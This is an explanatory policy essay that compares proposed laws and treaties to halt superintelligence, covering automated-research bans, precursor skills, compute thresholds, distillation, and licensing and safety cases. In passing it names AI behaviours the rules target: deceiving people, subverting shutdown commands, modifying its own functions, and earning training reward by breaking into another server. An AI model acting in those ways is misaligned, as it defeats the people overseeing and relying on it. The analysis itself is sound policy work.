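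Companies already do something similar. According to *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety by proposing and testing hypotheses. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. The comparison covers only two people and one problem, and the models might do much worse on research where success is harder to measure. However, the British test does not depend on whether AI is better than people at research. A similar project in London would probably be illegal from the day section 14 came into force if nobody approved the models' designs in advance.

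The essay also reports an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. The date is very uncertain because METR used a simple model based on recent trends, but the rule would apply long before then. Each recent model release has led to AI taking over more research tasks from people, according to the essay, so the longer a legislature waits, the more existing work the ban would interrupt.

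Anthropic's project was safety research, which the British draft does not exempt. Section 6 covers all AI research, including the design of evaluation methods. Some AI companies hope that AI systems will eventually work out how to control more powerful ones, and the ban would prevent the systems from attempting this with much autonomy. Scher and colleagues would consider that a small loss. They argue that the first systems capable of helping may not solve the problem quickly, and that it may be impossible to trust them with it. More capable systems would have a better chance, but creating them would bring about the danger that the research is meant to prevent.

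### Dangerous skills and ordinary ones

The British rules on precursor skills are less strict than the ban on automated research, because a developer can improve a skill without meaning to. Under section 5, the Home Secretary must specify four skills and may add more if both Houses agree. An AI counts as having a skill only if it can exercise it independently. It still meets this test if a person only supplies resources or carries out its instructions. A model that could guide a novice step by step through making a pathogen would therefore have the skill, even though the novice did all the laboratory work.

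The draft defines cyberattack capability as the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems. It defines manipulation as persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public, but excludes opinions and other conduct that human rights law protects as free expression.

The other two definitions are broad. An AI has the financial skill if it can obtain enough money, credit or revenue to buy services or equipment. The draft sets no minimum sum, so an agent that could run a small online shop and pay for its own server would arguably qualify. High-risk technology includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as vehicles and robots that could cause physical harm. An AI that could design a car unaided might count if a court thought the car presented a substantial risk to public safety.

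Deliberately making a material improvement in one of these skills falls under the main offence of developing ASI, but merely owning or running a model that has them is not an offence. Section 13 requires developers who have no such aim to take precautions, which the Home Secretary would set out in regulations. Developers would have to remove material that teaches the skills from their training data and make sure that training does not reward the skills. For example, a model that earns points for completing a task should not earn them if it does so by breaking into someone else's server. A developer who fails to take the precautions without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.

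Before making these regulations, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a written assessment of the dangers, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the precautions go no further than necessary. A review must follow at least every six months. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk, so a company with a tumour-detection model should have little to do to comply. These are fairly strong protections against arbitrary rules. They also require the government to explain publicly twice a year how a model acquires a skill like manipulation, although nobody understands this very well.

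The most difficult requirement concerns abilities that are not on the list but improve one that is, such as programming. A model that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can usually find one to exploit, and programming is also one of the main things AI companies sell. Strict regulations would have to limit programming ability in general, which would come close to halting general AI, while lenient ones would let hacking ability rise with each new model. Filtering training data works better for a skill that depends on specialised facts, such as the recipe for a nerve agent, than for manipulation, since a model can learn how people make decisions from novels, advice columns and almost anything else people write.

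The baseline for measuring an improvement is also unclear. Section 13 calls an improvement material if an expert would see "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". That works for a model that its developer has updated, but a model trained from scratch has no earlier capacity. A court could compare it with nothing, with the developer's previous model or with the best model on the market. Nearly every new general model would show a material improvement over nothing, but hardly any would show one over the best model on the market. The regulations may set thresholds, but these would count only as evidence.

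MIRI's plan has the same problem. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that inspectors would find it difficult to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI. Self-improvement is the precursor that gets the most attention, but *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of a project to identify risk thresholds, notes that there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

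### The American list

The Sanders–Casar bill refers to "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill would ban AI systems that display them. Stan, who links to the bill's section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds more like a reason to investigate a system than to ban it.

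Earlier descriptions of the bill differ in the same way. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders's office said the bill would outlaw systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, the new federal agency would instead monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities, which would give developers a chance to repair their systems.

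The choice matters because the reported list, read literally, describes systems that are already on sale. Any good language model can deceive a person when asked to bluff in a game, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions has arguably modified its functions. A flat ban on systems with the capacity to deceive would therefore outlaw most chatbots, which the sponsors presumably do not intend. Supervised removal would be less drastic, but it assumes that developers know how to remove an ability from a finished model without damaging the rest. The agency would probably end up deciding how much deception is too much, with advice from the expert board that the bill would create. Whatever it decided, a company could still have its agents do research, unless the agents were also modifying themselves, because the reported characteristics are all features of a system.

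### Restricting the research itself

The MIRI agreement restricts research according to what it would achieve, whether people or machines do it. Article VIII covers research that would materially advance progress towards ASI or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes better methods for training general AI, methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and prohibit anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain lawful, and the agreement encourages it.

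The difference from ControlAI's approach is clearest in particular cases. The table below omits each plan's limits on computing power, and its first column follows Miotti's account.

| Is it lawful? | *A Narrow Path* | UK draft bill | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents run experiments to improve a general model, and staff approve only the result | No | No | Only if classed as controlled |
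| People invent a cheaper way to train general AI | Yes | Usually | Only if classed as controlled |
| An AI designs a better AI chip on its own | Yes | No | Only if classed as controlled |
| People train a model that only detects tumours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They defend it on the grounds that AI improves through both more computing power and better methods, so if only one is limited, progress can continue through the other. On past trends, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 12 after four years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Eventually home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor those, even if that were possible.

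Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so much less computing power than current methods that limits on large training runs would not cover it.

The argument is sound for a halt lasting decades but much weaker for one lasting a year or two, because the yearly improvement would matter less and only a sudden jump could cause serious trouble. Research limits are therefore most valuable in plans for the longest halts. *A Narrow Path* aims for a 20-year halt but, according to Miotti, its ban on AIs improving AIs leaves human researchers free to keep finding better methods.

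The restrictions would severely limit open science within AI, though they are intended to have a negligible effect on other fields. The proposal relies partly on the precedent of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar law for AI would face the same challenge from a weaker position, because the methods are already in textbooks and on thousands of private computers. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA,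 but they were setting rules for their own laboratories and did not stop other work in genetics.

To enforce the research ban, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. Inspectors could interview people who used to research banned topics and monitor where they work now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. A government could plausibly keep track of that many people. But the drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice while developing an alternative kind of AI. The ban would be hardest to enforce against such a group, and nothing else in the agreement would help, because the limits on computing power would miss them too.

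A single country could begin with more limited measures. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic efforts start by restricting the publication and funding of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. On their own, these restrictions would affect universities more than the leading companies, which fund their own research and already keep much of it secret. To slow those companies, a government would have to restrict their internal research, as section 14 of the British draft does for automated research.

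## Limits on training compute

A compute threshold is simpler to apply than bans on dangerous skills and automated research, which depend on judgements about what a model can do or who approved an experiment. The law sets a number of FLOP, and a duty or prohibition applies to any training run that uses more. A developer can calculate the total before the run begins, because it has already chosen the size of the model and the amount of training data. An inspector can check that figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

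The drafters accept that training compute is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

The consequences of crossing a compute threshold differ between proposals. Suppose a company plans a training run of 2×10^25 FLOP, about what GPT-4 took. Under ControlAI's US proposal, it would need a licence. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would have to wait until a new federal department had written its rules. MIRI's agreement would forbid the run because it is 20 times the agreement's hard cap. Aguirre also proposes a hard cap, but his is high enough that the company would only have to report its compute totals and meet whatever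 safety rules applied to a model of that ability.

### Converting operations into models and chips

Engineers estimate a language model's training compute with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more operations per parameter.

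For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.7×10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so N is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 3×10^24 FLOP, the same figure that Scher and colleagues give.

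The table below converts the main thresholds into model sizes and chip-time. It assumes 170 tokens per parameter, as in the 100-billion-parameter example, and H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Use | Parameters | Tokens | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI monitoring | 3 billion | 0.5 trillion | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | MIRI cap | 31 billion | 5 trillion | 3 days |
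| 10^25 | ControlAI licence, Sanders–Casar pause | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 29 days |
| 10^27 | Aguirre cap | 1 trillion | 170 trillion | 8 years |

Developers can trade model size against data, so a 10^25 limit would also allow a 50-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much text. Estimates of training time depend on the assumed utilisation. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22, which is right only if the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, they would take 18 days.

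A law must also define what counts as an operation, because chips perform more operations per second when they work with shorter, less precise numbers. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) notes that precision and chip design can change measured performance by a factor of ten or more, and uses 16-bit operations as the standard. MIRI's agreement applies the higher of two counts, the number of operations actually performed and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. A developer therefore could not get under the cap by switching to 8-bit arithmetic and counting each operation as half.

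### Where each plan draws the line

ControlAI's US submission requires a licence for any developer aiming to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. The plan's prohibitions still apply below that threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk and gives the developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

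The Sanders–Casar pause uses the same compute threshold but covers more work. The definition Stan reports applies to the whole system, so even a small change to an existing model could count as work on an advanced system. For example, a university group that spent an afternoon adapting the freely downloadable Llama 3.1 405B to legal documents might have to stop. Casar's assurance in Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI depends on this threshold, because most narrow systems fall far below it, as do the smaller language models that companies run on laptops and phones.

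PauseAI's proposal would allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their developers could guarantee safety. PauseAI has defined such systems as those with more than 10^25 FLOP of training, more than a trillion parameters, or abilities that experts expect to exceed GPT-4's. These criteria can give different results for the same model. For example, a model of the DeepSeek type could have over a trillion parameters but need much less than 10^25 FLOP to train, because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time.

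Under MIRI's agreement, governments would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

The agreement's third threshold limits post-training, meaning any further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP. Without this limit, a developer could keep improving a model trained before the agreement. Governments cannot stop people from using the many such models already on the internet, but they can prevent large modifications. Within the limit, a developer could still train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion more tokens, roughly 1% of its original training data. The definitions do not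 specify whether compute from successive small modifications is added together, and 100 runs just below the monitoring line would total almost 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues set their cap low on purpose, because they think a cap that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. They note that arms treaties have also set limits below what countries already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. An overly low cap would stop many harmless projects, but the agreement's technical body could approve larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

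Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is a thousand times higher, and when he proposed it in March 2025 it was above any existing model. He does not expect it to prevent AGI, because he writes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to do that. He relies on liability and licensing for systems near human level and uses the cap as a backstop against superintelligence. In an earlier essay, he was more worried about scale and predicted that systems trained beyond about 10^26 would at first be much better versions of existing ones, but that developers would soon afterwards enter unknown territory. His cap would allow training runs up to ten times larger than that threshold.

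ControlAI's British draft sets no number, though the Home Secretary could perhaps refer to training compute in the regulations on precautions.

### Which models the lines would have caught

By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. They include famous models and others well behind the frontier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5×10^24. MIRI's cap would have stopped developers from training any of them.

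The 10^25 threshold would have covered GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10^24. The omission matters because R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests of mathematics and programming. Investors were so surprised that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. An American licensing system with this threshold would have let a company train R1 without a license, though it would not have applied to DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, at any threshold.

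The leading companies generally do not publish the training compute of their 2026 models. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, are around 5×10^26, and the most capable general models released since then very likely used at least 10^25. Companies now have data centres as fast as 400,000 H100s or more. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^25 in under a day and 10^27 in about ten weeks. The ControlAI and Sanders–Casar limits would therefore cover every serious attempt to train a frontier model from scratch. Aguirre's cap might cover some of the newest models or none.

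Another American bill, the Senate's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets an intermediate threshold for testing advanced systems, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the rule by training with integer operations. The threshold would have excluded GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and all of DeepSeek's models up to R1.

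### Better algorithms

A threshold restricts less each year because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, based on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study's margin of error is wide, with the compute needed for the same performance halving every five to fourteen months. Aguirre cites an older measurement from image recognition, where the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concludes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as quickly.

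At a threefold annual improvement, a 10^25 run could match a present-day 10^27 run in a little over four years. Given the margin of error in that rate, it could take from just under three years to almost eight. At the threefold rate, the thousandfold gap between MIRI's cap and Aguirre's equals about six years of progress.

DeepSeek-V3 suggests that the central rate, a threefold improvement each year, is not far off. It appeared a little over two years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, used about a seventh of the compute, and was better at most things. At the central rate, a model equal to GPT-4 would have needed about a twelfth of the compute. This is only one pair of models, however. Both measured rates also predate the period in which AI systems began doing a large part of AI companies' research, so the present rate could well be higher.

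Scher and colleagues set the MIRI cap slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, partly to leave a buffer. If the threefold rate has held, a 10^24 run in December 2026 would produce a model about as good as a 4×10^24 run would have produced when they set the cap. That is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, so most of the buffer would be gone before any government had signed. They warned that models trained at the cap would be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time the agreement took effect.

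A cap might slow the research progress that makes it less effective. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new method works for large models, and a cap would prevent the largest ones. They could still test thousands of ideas on small models, and many of these would also work on large ones. MIRI's plan also restricts research, and it allows runs in the monitored band to use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would test models from that band, so if a 10^23 run produced a surprisingly capable model, the technical body would at least know that the cap was becoming less effective.

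If the Sanders–Casar pause lasted only a year, ordinary algorithmic progress would make the strongest legal model about as good as one trained today with 3×10^25 FLOP, which is still well behind the current frontier.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability without repeating the compute-intensive training that produced it. Aguirre notes that the figure of 10^25 FLOP for human-competitive AI applies to a model built from scratch, and that starting from an existing model, either by training it further or by using it to train a new one, can take considerably less compute.

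DeepSeek has shown how little compute it can take to train a model on another model's outputs. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples and trained several smaller models on them, including a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already built. Even if each example ran to 10,000 tokens and that model was trained on all of them three times, C ≈ 6ND gives only about 5×10^21 FLOP, less than half of MIRI's monitoring threshold. This training made the model a strong reasoner, but a law that counted only this last step would give inspectors no reason to examine it.

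A law could also count the compute used to train the teacher. Aguirre's cap applies to the "total compute going into any AI model output", which could be read to include it. Counting it would be fair but hard to administer, because almost every new model learns from some of the AI-written text that now fills the internet. ControlAI's proposal addresses distillation more directly by banning AIs of any size from improving AIs. MIRI's agreement would still allow distillation from existing models in small runs, unless the technical body classed it as restricted research. The damage would be limited because the agreement would stop anyone from training a stronger teacher.

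### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers once used nearly all their compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They now also use a great deal for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3. By Scher and colleagues' rounded figures, V3 took 3×10^24 FLOP and R1 took 4×10^24, including V3's training, so the additional training used perhaps a third as much compute as the original. The additional training made the model far better at mathematics.

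The simple formula also undercounts this kind of training. The model may write 50 long solutions to a problem, only three of them correct, and generating all 50 takes compute even if the developer discards most of them. A developer near a threshold would want to count this as running the model rather than as training, which is how a regulator would want to count it. MIRI's definition supports the regulator's reading, since it covers any computational process that optimises a model's parameters and specifically names reinforcement learning. MIRI's separate post-training limit would probably have prevented R1, which seems to have exceeded 10^23 several times over.

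ControlAI's submission does not specify whether later training counts towards the 10^25. If it does not, a developer could pretrain a model to 9×10^24 and then apply as much reinforcement learning as it liked. The plan's application licence might cover the resulting model, because the regulator would check modifications that enhance an approved model's capabilities, but a model that never needed a training licence may not be an approved model. The Sanders–Casar definition seems to avoid the problem by counting all of a system's training.

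### Computing power at run time

A trained model can also do better if it uses more computation to answer. Reasoning models generate thousands or even millions of tokens before giving an answer, and a developer can run many copies and choose the best result. Scher and colleagues call this an early sign that large training runs may matter less than they used to. They think their agreement would work if governments adopted it soon, but that the situation could deteriorate if governments wait.

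A limit on training compute would not restrict the compute a model uses to produce answers after training. A 100-billion-parameter model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a million tokens of reasoning would take about 2×10^17 FLOP. If training the model took 10^25 FLOP, a company could produce about 50 million such answers with the same amount of compute.

Of these drafters, only Aguirre proposes a direct limit on running speed. Governments would start by capping the computation an AI system uses to produce its outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s, the full theoretical speed of about 100,000 H100s. The cap would apply to the combined speed of connected models, so a company could not avoid it by splitting one system into many cooperating parts. Developers would have to report any system that runs above 10^18 FLOP/s or whose total compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. At first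 they could submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, the chips would attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output.

His 2024 essay estimates that a system like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text as fast as a person. On that basis, the speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would still allow a system to work at 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed.

The true figure is probably much higher. The estimate uses a leaked number for GPT-4 of 560 trillion operations per token, which at two operations per parameter would require a model with 280 trillion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 0.8 trillion operations per token. At seven tokens a second, Aguirre's figure for human speed, Llama would use about 6×10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap would allow 18 million copies of it to run at that speed as one connected system. His number may be a fair guide to how much hardware a single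 conversation occupies, because chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, but a limit in FLOP/s counts only arithmetic. If the aim is to keep AI from outthinking the institutions that supervise it, the starting figure of 10^20 looks much too high.

### Who may change the number

Since every threshold weakens with time, the procedure for changing it may matter more than the starting figure. ControlAI would have an AI Safety Board of experts define and revise the licensing thresholds, with input from industry, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. A board can act faster than Congress, but it can raise a threshold as easily as lower it, and the companies it consults would have strong reasons to ask for a higher one.

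Neither Sanders and Casar's summary nor the press reports describe a power to revise the 10^25 figure. If the statute fixes it, Congress would have to pass an amendment for each revision, which might be tolerable for a pause but not for the permanent approval system that follows. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* is more flexible, since it lets the responsible cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule.

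Aguirre describes both caps as "adjustable as appropriate" by the jurisdictions that host AI systems, and thinks a larger or smaller number might be justified as people learn more about how AI ability grows with compute. *Keep the Future Human* assigns the method of counting compute to standards bodies, beginning with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but does not say which official would decide to change the cap. Governments would also have to change their caps together, because if one country cut its cap to 10^26 and its neighbour did not, developers could train their models in the neighbouring country.

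MIRI's agreement has the most detailed procedure for changing a threshold. The head of the technical body can change one immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto. This protects both countries from an overzealous official, but disagreement leaves the old threshold in place while algorithms continue to improve, so a government that wanted a looser cap could get one in effect by vetoing changes.

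If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell threefold each year, a cap that kept the strongest legal model at the same level would have to fall to about 1.2×10^22 FLOP after four years. That is close to the present monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could perform that much computation in about three weeks. Those chips cost around $500,000 in total in 2025, which many university departments could have afforded.

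## Licences, approvals and regulators

A compute threshold determines which training runs the law covers. ControlAI's American proposal, the Sanders–Casar bill and Aguirre's essay would let the developer of a covered model ask an official for permission to go ahead. ControlAI's British draft provides for no such official, and MIRI's agreement would let inspectors approve only smaller runs and a few special uses.

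Suppose an American company wants to train a general model with 3×10^25 FLOP, which would take about six weeks in its own data centre of 20,000 H100s. It plans to sell the model as a coding agent that works for hours without supervision and to let other firms build products on it.

### ControlAI's three licences

Under ControlAI's 2025 submission, the company would need a training licence because the run exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its application would have to include a detailed plan for managing the risks of developing the model and deploying it for its intended use, with procedures for shutting the system down if the risks became unacceptable. The company would therefore have to decide what the model is for before training it, which is awkward for a model whose main attraction is that customers can use it for almost anything. ControlAI sets no deadline for the regulator's decision and does not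 say what the regulator must find before granting a licence.

The company would also need a compute licence, which covers cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s. If it rented its chips, the cloud provider would hold the licence instead. The holder must track its hardware and check its customers. The threshold equals only about 100 H100s, which would need nearly eight years to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. Some universities and medium-sized firms would therefore need a compute licence but never a training licence. ControlAI does not explain why the threshold is so low, but it may be meant to stop a developer from spreading one large run across many small sites.

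Finally, anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and have to declare the application's purpose and sector. The company would need one for its coding agent, and so would a medical software firm that used the model to sort hospital patients by urgency. Approval would be automatic if the application were substantially similar to one already licensed and added no significant capability. A second firm with nearly the same hospital product would avoid a full review, though it would still need any approval that medical regulators require. ControlAI included this licence partly because some members of Congress want to regulate AI sector by sector. Without the licence, a company could build a dangerous general model and seek approval for one narrow use.

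American medical device law has a similar shortcut. A manufacturer may sell many kinds of device after showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Over several generations, devices can become very different from any that doctors tested on patients. DePuy, a maker of artificial joints, used this route to sell a metal hip implant in the United States without a clinical trial, and recalled it in 2010 because too many were failing. An AI regulator could reduce this danger by comparing each application with the last one it fully examined, rather than the last one it approved.

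### The charter and the final approval

The Sanders–Casar bill would start with a pause for companies. According to Stan, it would take effect immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was "fully staffed" and had issued clear rules. After that, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. A chartered company would then have to file a plan before development and, Roll Call reports, get final approval before releasing the model to the public.

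A charter seems to be permission to be in the business, like a national bank's charter, while the plan and the final approval each concern one system. If the department could withdraw charters, it could influence a company's general conduct. For example, a developer that hid accidents might lose the right to build any advanced model. The published descriptions do not list the conditions for getting or keeping a charter.

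Reviewing a project twice makes sense because the two reviews can use different evidence. Before training, officials can ask for changes while they are still cheap, and afterwards they can test the finished model. By the second review, though, the company will have spent about $40 million on computing alone, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and will press hard for approval. The final approval also applies only to public release, so the company could perhaps finish the model and use it to write its own software without ever releasing it. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, but monitoring is weaker than requiring approval for use.

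The requirement that the AI department be "fully staffed" before the pause ends could also cause trouble. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but Senate Republicans blocked confirmation of a director until July 2013 because they wanted to change the bureau's structure. If a similar dispute left the AI department without a secretary, a literal reading of the requirement would keep the pause in force for years. The sponsors might not mind, since they favour caution. A president who disliked the pause could also try to end it early by declaring a small department fully staffed.

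Casar defended mandatory approval by telling reporters that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He is right about medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, but most software has never needed approval before sale. The main disagreement is over whether frontier AI is more like those products or like most software.

### Aguirre's registration and tiers

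The worked example in the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human begins with the US government asking companies to stop any training run above 10^27 FLOP. A step called "US oversight and licensing" follows within about a year. The company in the example would only have to register its run in a government database, because the run is far below the cap. Registration is weaker than a licence because the company informs the government and can proceed without approval. The hardware does require permission, since large clusters of chips would need regular authorisation from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

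Aguirre adds a stricter scheme, with rules that depend on how many of three traits an AI is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 only in generality, so their developers could train them freely but might need approval for some uses. A developer whose system is strong in two of the traits must register before training, and needs independent audits and an approved safety case before release. For a system strong in all three, which is how Aguirre defines AGI, a national authority must approve the safety and security plan before training. The developer must then guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level and show, among other things, that the system has an off-switch nobody can remove.

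The company's coding agent would probably belong in the AGI tier if it can work alone for hours and matches experts across a broad range of tasks. But the rules for training depend on what the model will be able to do, and nobody knows that for certain until training ends. A developer could honestly expect a model to be strong in only two of the three properties and find that it is strong in all three, or could pretend to expect only two. The authority would probably have to estimate the model's abilities from the developer's previous model and the size of the new training run.

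A developer of highly general, capable and autonomous AI would also face strict liability, so it would pay for any harm the system caused even if it had been careful. If it qualified for a "safe harbor", it would return to ordinary liability, which usually requires fault. Most safe harbors require an agency or an accredited auditor to approve a safety case, but a developer whose computing is below a set threshold need only supply credible estimates. That threshold must be at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps, so it could be as high as 10^26 FLOP for training. If regulators chose that figure, a developer might need advance approval because its model is AGI and still avoid strict liability because its training run is small. A lower threshold would prevent this mismatch, and the need for one grows each year as algorithms improve.

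### No licence to apply for

Under MIRI's agreement, the company could not lawfully train its model at all, because the run is 30 times the cap and a general coding agent is not one of the special uses.

If the company moved its project to London, it would have nobody to apply to for approval under ControlAI's British draft. It would have to follow the precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes, keep its research from becoming too automated, and decide for itself whether the project was lawful. Following the precautions would help in court but would not guarantee an acquittal. Developers of harmless systems would not have to wait for approval, and the government would never have to certify that a powerful model is safe. However, the Home Office might not hear of a dangerous project until it was well under way.

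A criminal ban can also coexist with licences. The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a licence from an independent authority. No licence could authorise a few acts, such as keeping an embryo for more than 14 days. An AI law on that model would ban superintelligence outright and require licences for powerful systems that fall short of it.

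ControlAI's earlier plans were close to this. *A Narrow Path* combined prohibitions with licences in October 2024, and the US submission did the same five months later. In the 2026 British draft, ControlAI kept the prohibitions and made breaking them a serious crime, but it dropped the licences, the compute threshold and the new regulator without giving a reason in the draft.

The audience may be part of the explanation. The US submission answered a request from an administration that wanted American dominance in AI, and ControlAI presented its regulator as a partner to industry. In Britain, a private member's bill that would require significant new public spending needs a money resolution, which only the government can propose. That is a good reason to avoid creating a regulator, although the draft's inspections would also cost money. ControlAI may also have moved towards prohibition because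 it believed, as it argued in 2025, that nobody knows how to make AGI safe. If that is right, a licensing office must either refuse every applicant near that level or approve systems it cannot vouch for.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

British regulators have long experience with safety cases. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended requiring operators to show that each installation was safe instead of merely following detailed rules. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a gas leak will not reach the living quarters. The operator breaks this into smaller claims, supports each with tests or calculations, and explains why together they are enough, and the regulator checks the argument for gaps.

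In such a licensing system, the developer bears the burden of proof, so the regulator should refuse a licence if the evidence is inconclusive. In an English criminal court, the prosecution bears the burden, and the jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. This difference matters a great deal for superintelligence because experts will often disagree about what a model could do. ControlAI's British draft reduces the difference by presuming a substantial risk when a developer has materially improved a precursor skill, and by making individuals prove their own defence. A company with a persuasive expert witness would still have a better chance with a jury than with a sceptical licensing panel. But a company that is refused a licence only loses a product, while a conviction could put its directors in prison, so cautious directors might stay further away from prohibited work under criminal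 law.

For the company's coding agent, the five texts compare as follows.

| Plan | Before training | Before release | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, US submission | Licence | Application licence and safety case | Probably refusal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Charter and plan | Final approval | Unstated |
| Aguirre's tiers | Approved plan | Safety case | Refusal |
| MIRI agreement | Forbidden | Not applicable | Not applicable |
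| UK draft bill | Precautions | No approval needed | Probably acquittal |

A developer of a tumour detector could probably make a good safety case today. For a general system, the simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Developers of early chatbots could say this with some confidence, but the argument becomes less convincing as models become more capable. The developer must then argue that its safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, or that the model would not try.

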